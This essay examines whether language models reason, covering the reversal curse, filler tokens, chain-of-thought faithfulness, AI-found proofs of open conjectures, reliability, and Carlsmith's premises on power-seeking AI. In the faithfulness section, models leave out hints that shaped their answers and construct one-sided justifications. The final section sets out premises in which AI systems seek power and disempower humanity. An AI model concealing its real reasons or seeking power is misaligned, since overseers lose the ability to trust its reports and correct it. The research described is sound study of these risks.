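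The reversal curse has weakened but not disappeared. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B. For example, a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may fail to name her son when given her name. Two-hop questions, which require a model to combine two facts it knows, also remain harder than they should be. To answer "Where was the composer of *Finlandia* born?", the model must first identify Sibelius.

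Recent work suggests that the reversal curse is partly a problem of recall, since a model can fail a reversed question even when it has stored the answer. Researchers at Google and the Technion tested whether a model had stored a fact by cutting off a Wikipedia passage just before the answer and letting the model continue. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) reports that the two models had stored 95–98% of the facts. When asked for the facts directly, they missed 26–34%, according to *GPT-5也会话到嘴边想不起来，谷歌测了450万次* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Letting the models think before answering reduced this to 11–12%. The failures were most common with obscure facts and reversed questions.

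Publication delays make it harder to know which failures are current. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old (almost 16 months) when the results appeared. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 article that reported students outperforming "generative AI" on biology questions, based on tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The studies of riddles and everyday logic are more up to date, but even they did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

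A single failure is not enough to show that transformers cannot reason. If a newer transformer succeeds at the same task, the failure came from the earlier model or its training. By that test, most of the 22 expired findings were never limits of the architecture, unless the newer models differ in some design feature that matters. To count as a limit of the architecture, a failure should also persist when the model is allowed to think at length, and it should not be a mistake that people make for the same reason. The reversal curse and two-hop questions are stronger candidates than most because traces of them remain after two years of rapid progress at several companies. But a model that is allowed to write "the composer of *Finlandia* is Sibelius" before it answers can turn a two-hop question into two easy ones.

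## Whether the written steps produce the answer

When a model writes "the composer of *Finlandia* is Sibelius" and then names his birthplace, it seems to have used the sentence to get the answer. This interpretation combines three claims. The first is that writing text before answering makes a correct answer more likely. The second is that the content of the text matters, so different words would have led to a different answer. The third is that the chain of thought is faithful, meaning it reports what led the model to its answer.

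None of these claims implies the next. Extra text might help only because it gives the network more computation, in which case a row of dots could help as much. The content might also determine the answer without revealing where the conclusion came from. Suppose a note in the prompt says that the answer is C, and the model writes a one-sided argument for C without mentioning the note. The argument may well produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the conclusion came from the note. The written steps can also describe a correct method without affecting the answer, if the network works out the result separately.

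Few researchers doubt that chains of thought improve answers. Researchers test the other two claims by changing the written steps or the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes, or by examining the network's internal computations.

### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer on a problem called 3SUM. The model gets a list of multi-digit items and must decide whether the list contains three items whose digits, in every position, add up to a number ending in zero. For the items 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

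On lists of 12 items, the model had low accuracy when it answered immediately, even with five times as much training. When it could produce a row of dots first, it was always right. Each dot gives the network another set of vectors to compute with. In one layer, a dot's vector can collect two items and add them, and in the next it can check whether a third item brings the sum to zero. The final position then only has to check whether any dot has a match. This works because no pair's sum depends on another's, so the network can process all the pairs at once.

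Dots do not help in the same way with a strictly serial problem, such as tracking five objects through a long list of shuffles. Each new order depends on the previous one, and a dot cannot carry what the top layer has just computed back to the first layer, as a written result can. The theorem about TC0 therefore still applies.

Pfau and colleagues' model learned to use the dots only when its training also included chains that listed the pair sums. It did not learn to use them from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do when people work through a problem. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, did no better with dots than without them.

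*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that some large open models now benefit from filler, either dots or counting "1 2 3 4 5", with no special training. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of small systems of equations when it answered immediately and 61% after filler. Kimi K2 went from 18% to 36%, while Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar size, gained little on one task and nothing on addition. The gains don't conflict with the theorem because the equations, though they have to be solved in order, take only a few steps, which fit within a large model's layers.

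### Search records from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Kambhampati's group, tested whether a model's written steps have to be relevant to the problem to help it find the answer. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models were trained on only the mazes and their solutions. Others were also given a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored each maze before finding the path. A third set was given swapped records, so that each maze came with the record of an unrelated one.

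| Text before the solution in training | Correct paths on new mazes of the same type |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| The maze's own search record | 79.9% |
| Another maze's search record | 83.3% |

The models trained on swapped records wrote records that were never valid for the maze they were solving, yet they found the path slightly more often than models trained on correct records. When the researchers mixed correct and swapped records, accuracy dipped. They concluded that it matters more for training text to be consistent than to be meaningful.

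Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also weaken the link between its written steps and its solution. Valmeekam and colleagues took a model trained on correct records from a different type of maze and trained it further by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

These results show that a model can gain from intermediate text unrelated to the problem, but not that a model trained on relevant text ignores it. When the first model trained on correct records found a correct path, its record was completely valid 97.7% of the time. For a model trained on fewer mazes, the figure was only 52% on the hardest mazes, which Valmeekam and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. But the records for those mazes contain more than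 800 operations, and one wrong operation makes the whole record invalid, so an error rate below one in a thousand operations would be enough to produce the 52% figure.

The number of steps a model wrote was a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long sequences of steps for an empty grid, sometimes until it reached its length limit. An empty grid is trivial for a person or for A*, but unlike anything in the model's training.

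### How much each step matters

Researchers can also measure the effect of a single step in a chain that an existing model has written. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, stop the model right after a step, make it answer, and record the probability of the answer it reached with the full chain. Then they slightly alter the numbers in that step and measure how far the probability moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well:

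score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The second measurement detects steps such as a double-check, which may affect the answer only if something earlier is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy.

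The measure probably undercounts useful steps. An early step may be essential to later ones but barely help a model that has to answer immediately after it, because the model can't yet reach the answer with or without that step. The deletion test has a related problem, since the remaining text may state the answer. He and colleagues shuffled the sentences in a chain and found that a model can often just find the answer in the text. A training experiment gives better evidence that many steps are unnecessary. After Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 300 shortened chains, it used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right.

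### Planting an error halfway

If a model relies on its written steps, a wrong step should lead it to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model without reasoning training:

| Problems | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answers after a planted error |
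|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy problems, Gemma usually continued as if the error were not there, so the altered step cannot have determined the answer in those cases. Gemma depended much more on the text when the problems were harder. Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations in the grade-school problems and planted misleading statements in the other two sets. But when they used the same kind of error on easy and hard problems, it still misled Gemma far less often on the easy ones. Changed numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on the hard set's multi-step arithmetic. Gemma might have gotten some of these answers wrong anyway, since it is less reliable on hard problems. However, the continuations that ended in a wrong answer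 also repeated more of the planted words, which suggests that the error was at least partly responsible.

Reasoning models are much harder to mislead. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of thought of nine open models on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. They inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and let each model continue eight times. In most cases, the models still solved nearly every problem in a majority of the eight attempts. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row.

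One problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original number. The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The researchers inserted a made-up rule about multiplying by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the question and set up the correct equation. Such expressions of doubt became more frequent after almost every kind of interference.

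Models that recover in this way may still be using the written steps, as a person does when they catch a slip by rereading their working. Having another model reword the chain without changing its meaning did more lasting damage than the false facts. The rewording removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style, often with much shorter chains, and made more mistakes. This shows that the wording itself influenced the answer.

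In other cases the answer must have come from something other than the written steps. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often gave a correct final answer even when an injected error had corrupted their chain of thought.

The words that make a chain of thought readable may not be the parts that help produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that deleting everything except numbers and symbols from chains for multiplication and similar tasks made little difference. On this account, the chain mainly stores intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) generalises the idea and recommends treating the tokens as the saved state of a computation rather than as an explanation in English.

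### Hints that the model does not mention

A chain that stores the right intermediate results may still leave out what changed the answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested for this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer, an answer hidden in data attached to the question, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its chain mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left it out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

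Anthropic then trained a model in settings that rewarded choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The model learned to choose those answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. For example, given a hint that fish increases cancer risk, a model might argue at length that it does without mentioning the hint.

Other models acknowledge the influence of hints more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models the same kinds of hint, and the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training methods and model family predicted the rate better than size did, which suggests that the transformer design does not determine faithfulness. However, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

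If a hint is correct and the model doesn't mention it, the model may simply have solved the problem on its second try. An unmentioned hint may also have influenced the answer by changing the argument in the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found evidence of this, so some chains that fail the hint test still help produce the answer. It also found that models mentioned hints much more often with a larger computing budget, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

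Anthropic also cautions that the questions in its study did not require a chain of thought, and that a model may be less able to leave out its real reasons when it needs the text to solve the problem. Making the questions harder did not have this effect, since models mentioned hints less often on the harder ones. But a hint that gives away the answer removes the need to work it out, however hard the question is.

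Unfaithful chains of thought also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when asked the reverse question. At least one of those arguments probably just justifies an answer the model was going to give anyway. Models trained to reason still did this, though less than others.

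### Intermediate steps inside the network

Researchers often cannot tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it made a two-step inference or recalled a memorised association. A model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have identified Texas first, or it may have linked Dallas directly to Austin because the two names often occur together.

Researchers at Anthropic traced this example inside a version of Claude. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation built from "features", patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they report that the features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

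If the model had relied on a direct link between Dallas and Austin, replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model would not have produced the capital of California. The swap therefore shows that the model used the state as an intermediate step, without writing it down, and applied the same operation, finding the capital, to whatever state it was given. Right and wrong answers alone could not have shown this.

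The same research found that Claude planned ahead when writing verse. According to TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, which introduces an interview with one of the researchers, Claude chose the rhyming word "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it. A model that produces one token at a time can therefore prepare for a token several words ahead.

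Research by Biran and others, described by Brauer and colleagues, helps explain why two-hop questions remain hard. The researchers found that models identify the linking item, such as the composer, in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. When the researchers copied information from late layers back into earlier ones, the models corrected up to 66% of their wrong answers. Writing down the composer's name has a similar effect, because the model then processes the name again from the first layer.

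Brauer and colleagues examined what models compute while producing dots. They paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with questions that added the same number to a different fact. They then copied the vectors stored at the dots in one question into the other. The answer to the question the vectors came from typically rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots looked the same in both cases, so the information must have been in the vectors. That the model didn't switch answers more often suggests that it also got information by other routes.

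Using another language model to interpret the network's internal signals, the researchers recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values in this hidden work. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations in writing, each value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down, so on these simple problems the written steps did match steps in the computation.

Finding information inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. Jia and Mu could predict from a model's internal vectors whether it would follow a planted error, but pushing the vectors in the corresponding direction usually did not change its behaviour. Successful swaps are therefore more valuable as evidence, but they are rare. Jia and Mu describe circuit tracing as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. Researchers have therefore traced only a tiny part of what these models compute, and nobody knows how often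 a model answers by steps like those in the Dallas case. No one has published such a trace for a long mathematical proof.

### The dispute over calling it thinking

OpenAI released only a summary of the chain of thought its model produced in solving the unit distance problem, and two experts rewrote that summary with the help of another model. Bubeck, however, told Quanta Magazine that people who wonder how the model solved the problem can look at its chain of thought, because the company has released it. Readers can use such a summary to check that the argument is sound, but not to find out what the original text contributed. Outside researchers also cannot run the experiments described above on chains they never see. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also keep their models' raw chains private.

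Kambhampati doubts that a language model would describe its reasoning before giving the solution, because he thinks describing it is much harder than guessing the answer. He and his colleagues suggest treating the chain as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, a useful addition A is one for which

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

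Under this description, A doesn't have to make sense to a reader. It could be a valid derivation, a few words that help the model retrieve something similar from its training, or a row of dots. The description fits all the experiments because it allows for all of these, so it can't be used to tell which one A is. Even a correct proof that a model writes and then relies on fits the description, because the proof is a useful addition to the prompt.

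Kambhampati and colleagues have a stronger case when they warn that a chain shouldn't be trusted just because it sounds human. In one of their studies, people who could not check the solutions themselves accepted more wrong answers when they also saw the model's chain of thought or a summary of it. Kambhampati and colleagues are less convincing when they dismiss words like "aha", because a single extra token can matter. In von Recum and colleagues' logic problems, adding "Wait" after an irrelevant passage near the start of a chain raised the models' recovery rate by about 20 percentage points. This shows that the word changes what the model does next, but not whether the model has a moment of insight.

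The evidence supports a position between the two. Much of a chain of thought may be unnecessary, especially on easy problems, and it often leaves out some of the model's reasons. On harder problems, models depend on what they have written, and in a few simple cases researchers have matched the writing to computation inside the network. These experiments don't establish Bubeck's stronger claim that the model reasons as a human would, because none of them compares the model's internal process with a person's.

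Citing a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, Kambhampati and colleagues say that people's explanations of their own thinking, given afterwards, may also reveal little about how they reached a conclusion. People often give such explanations to teach or persuade someone. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more like the notes a person makes on scratch paper while solving a problem. But those notes don't usually record why the person tried one approach and not another, or that they looked at a neighbour's answer. Such omissions are a reason not to rely on the text as an explanation, but they don't show that the person or the model did no reasoning.

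## New mathematical results and reliability in ordinary work

If reasoning means reliably reaching correct new results, how a model found a result matters less than whether it is correct, whether it is new and how often such attempts fail. In 2026 language models settled several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. These results don't establish that models are reliable in ordinary work, because a model that sometimes solves a famous problem may still make frequent mistakes where nothing checks its answers.

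### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid gives more. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, each point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance one: four along the grid lines and eight in slanting directions, because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/65, each has 36. But a finer grid also needs many more points. The best grids have about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and this exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts seem to have agreed.

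OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The proof starts from the same idea as the grid. If each grid point is treated as a complex number a + bi, the slanting directions come from fractions of length one, such as (3 + 4i)/5. Erdős's method gets more directions by using larger denominators, while the model's keeps the denominators bounded and uses larger and larger number systems, called number fields.

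Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version. The number of points is at most A^f and the number of unit distances is at least about B^f, where f grows with the number field and A and B are constants, with B larger than A. So, roughly,

number of unit distances ≥ (number of points)^(log B / log A)

and the exponent stays above 1 by the same amount however large f becomes. In the simplified proof the margin is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote it, has raised it to 0.014.

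OpenAI tested a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems that people had chosen. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one shot. People then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model, and outside mathematicians checked the argument.

Some AI systems for mathematics, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, search for proofs with the help of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether Lean had helped with the unit distance proof, he answered that people don't use Lean when they reason. A later Lean version of the proof, in *Beyond the Library* (2026), has 14,831 lines and takes two earlier theorems as given.

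Most of what the proof uses was already in the literature. Number theorists had long known how to build the infinite sequences of number fields it needs, and others had used such sequences to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number field grow without limit in this problem. Alon and colleagues found part of the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle", because a stronger theorem in the literature would have simplified it. This is slight evidence against the idea that the model just retrieved the relevant results, since good retrieval should have found the stronger theorem.

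Bubeck told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). The number theorist Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quotes, thinks the paper shows that models can have original and ingenious ideas. The two seem to disagree more about how much credit a new combination of known tools deserves than about what happened. Much of human mathematics consists of such combinations.

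### Waves, polynomials and primes

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. As the company explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The models found the proof on 18 October and a Lean version existed a day later, so Lean confirmed an argument that was already complete. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reporting that most of the 377 results OpenAI released that month came from a single prompt.

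The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture fell in November. It concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of 0s and 1s while reading far fewer of the bits than an ordinary computer. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

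f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are. The proof shows that if the polynomial has degree d, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

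An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, finds the most influential bit of what remains, and repeats this until the polynomial is nearly constant. For most inputs, it can then estimate the probability that the quantum computer answers yes, and the number of bits it has read is at most a fixed power of T.

PSI (Physical Superintelligence), a start-up, built a research system that ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. On the third day, the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Lean accepted the proof, and the system then improved the result twice. The proof draws on earlier ideas, including some by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof and wrote an exposition for other experts. In *Aaronson-Ambainis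 Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) trusts the proof because Lean certified it and these experts read it. He does not know how much the software around the model contributed. Such software can use Lean to test partial arguments during a search as well as to check the finished proof.

People contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge says he decided that they would try to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided them to the right analogous case. Near the end, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

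Alpöge and Claude wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean. Alpöge released no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers checked the proof within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. They confirmed that the theorem in the code is the accepted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the exported proof. The result is certain, but mathematicians still have to work out why it is true.

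### What a new proof rules out

None of these proofs can be a copy of a published solution, because no solution had been published. Block's lookup-table machine could have produced them only if its programmers had already solved the problems. A lucky guess is not a serious possibility either. Someone who guesses whether a conjecture is true will be right half the time, but a long proof fails if one essential step is wrong and cannot be repaired.

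Even a new proof may have been assembled from familiar pieces. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a model may have absorbed so many examples of written steps that it can stitch together a plausible result, which someone then verifies. The unit distance proof, however, required combining results from distant fields so that each supplied exactly what the next step required. On the functional account, a process that did this reliably would be reasoning, even if all the pieces were familiar.

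A proof on its own is weak evidence of reliability in ordinary work. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000, a system that makes 3,000 attempts and discards the failures will find a proof 95% of the time. That proof would be as valid as any other, even though nearly all of the model's attempts were wrong.

### Mossel's objection

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel thinks results like these cannot yet support a scientific claim about reasoning. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) contrasts the view that models reason their way to new knowledge with the view that they reproduce other people's work without credit. He says that which view fits a given output depends on whether the training data contains a near-duplicate, and outsiders cannot search that data. Companies also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Without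 a transcript, nobody can tell how much the user's prompts contributed, and without a record of failed attempts, success may look more common than it is.

He concludes that claims that AI systems reason fail Karl Popper's test, which requires a scientific claim to be open to refutation. For any discovery attributed to an AI system, he wants the developers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the full log of prompts and replies.

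Hidden data is less of a problem when the question was famous and open, because a complete solution would have had to sit unnoticed in a company's data while specialists spent years looking for one. The claim that a proof is new can also be tested, since a single earlier proof would refute it. Nine mathematicians compared the unit distance argument with the literature and found its ingredients there, but not the argument. This differs from one of Mossel's examples, an AI system called GNoME. Researchers announced in 2023 that it had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, but experts later showed that many were unstable or trivial variations on known ones. Neither flaw applies to a verified proof that answers a question open for 80 years.

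Mossel's objection is stronger when the question is who had the idea. In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning they sometimes predict an infinite speed for a fluid. The night before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced that he and Alpöge had shown the same for the related Euler equations. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI but accepted that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. Lean certified this proof too, but a full transcript and searchable data might show where the idea came from, which a certificate cannot.

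Outsiders cannot rerun the experiments, but different companies have reached some of the same results. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. The theorem means that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof shows that the size must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c, and OpenAI's gives a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The different bounds suggest that neither company simply copied the other's proof. That two companies proved the same theorem also makes it less likely that such results depend on data peculiar to one company.

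The most serious gap in the evidence on how reliably the models reason is the missing record of failures. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was not among the results OpenAI released in October, since he assumes the company had tried it. Companies do disclose some failures. Anthropic described an earlier, unsuccessful attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, although it raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI also measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation, but only after it had the proof. Because the company picked a problem that a model had already solved, the success rate is weak evidence of how often the models solve open problems in general.

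Secrecy also makes the opposite view impossible to refute, because nobody can search the data to show that a model didn't retrieve its answer from there. Mossel accepts that, for now, either of his two accounts could be right. His objection doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, and it makes little difference to whether the famous ones are new. But secrecy prevents outsiders from dividing the credit or working out how often the method fails.

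### One success and fifty in a row

A mathematician with an open problem needs one correct proof, and ninety-nine failed attempts do no harm if someone can recognise the hundredth as correct. A person who relies on a model for daily work needs nearly every answer to be right. If attempts are independent, the same model can look excellent by one standard and useless by the other:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 50 attempts | 50 successes in a row |
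|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 99.5% | Practically zero |
| 90% | Practically certain | 0.5% |
| 99% | Practically certain | 61% |

Mondorf and colleagues found such a gap with grid puzzles. The best open-weight model they tested solved most individual grids, but it solved all ten grids of a puzzle much less often.

Checking a model's answers can close much of the gap. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best reasoning models work partly because ordinary software often guides them and verifies their output. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and a program that never makes mistakes checks its answers and allows up to three attempts per task. The model then fails only one task in 1,000, and its chance of completing 50 tasks in a row rises from 0.5% to 95%. The model itself is no better, and the gain disappears wherever no program can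 recognise a correct answer.

### Work that no program can check

The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

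Forecasts are harder to check, because the outcome is known only later. Mowshowitz describes a case in which Claude estimated a 0.05% chance that an effort to prove the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days would succeed, and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed. One bad forecast is weak evidence, and human forecasters were still predicting 2035 a week before the announcement. But Claude was very confident, and no program could have flagged its mistake the way Lean flags a gap in a proof.

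Neither weakness necessarily stops a model from proving a theorem. A proof checker would reject an invented lemma, and someone else has usually decided that the theorem matters and stated it exactly. For example, Aaronson and Ambainis had conjectured a statement about polynomials that would settle a question about quantum computers, and PSI's system started from that statement. A researcher writing a report has no such statement to aim at and must decide which true findings the reader needs.

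Models do make some choices of this kind within a problem. Alon and colleagues quote a line from the unit distance model's chain of thought: "Number fields deserve a closer look." The model looked for a counterexample where most experts expected a proof, and it chose a productive place to look. A bad choice there would have wasted only computing time, because the attempt to complete the proof would have failed, but no such failure reveals a poorly chosen finding in a report.

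### What checkable answers contribute to training

The same difference affects how models learn. In the method DeepSeek used, a program scores a group of answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. With arithmetic or code, a program can score millions of answers cheaply and almost without error. For a question such as which finding belongs in the first paragraph, people or another model must judge. If the judge cannot tell good answers from bad ones and scores them all the same, none is above average and the model learns nothing. If the judge scores confident answers above careful ones, training reinforces confidence. Models also tend to score their own output too highly, and a model acting as the judge may pass on that bias.

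Kambhampati attributes reasoning models' steady improvement at mathematics and coding to this training signal, since answers in those fields are either correct or not. He told Quanta Magazine that a model can improve this way without learning a general process of reasoning. That may be so, but knowing what caused the improvement doesn't tell us what the model learned.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, draws a much broader conclusion from the Riemann hypothesis. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. AI research has checkable results, since experiments can show whether a new training method works. But a training experiment takes far more time and computing power than checking a line of algebra, so a system can make fewer failed attempts and depends more on choosing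 good ideas to try.

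## What a forecast of an existential threat claims

Yudkowsky's conclusion from the Riemann hypothesis is about what AI systems will be able to do. Even if the same methods improve AI itself, the resulting systems would not necessarily threaten humanity. A forecast of catastrophe also needs claims about what the systems will aim at, who will deploy them and whether people could stop them. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI states these claims separately, so a reader who rejects the conclusion can say which one is wrong.

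### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith estimates the chance that all of the following will be true by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion. These systems will also make plans and understand how having more or less power would affect them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems.
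3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The probability he gives each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply them:

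0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 he raised this total from about 5% to more than 10%. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, puts the probability that advanced AI will destroy humanity's entire future in the "double digits", without giving a date.

Changing the probability of any one premise changes the product in the same proportion. If Carlsmith doubled his figure for the third premise to 80%, the total would rise to about 10%. If he thought the systems in the first premise had only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, the total would fall to 0.8%. Certainty that they were feasible would raise it to only 7.9%, and certainty about the incentives as well would raise it to 9.9%. On his figures, evidence about feasibility could therefore bring his estimate close to zero but could not double it, unless the evidence also changed his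 view of the later premises. It might do that if the systems arrived early and left little time to make them safe.

The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives their median answers:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
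|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Harder to align | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses its power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

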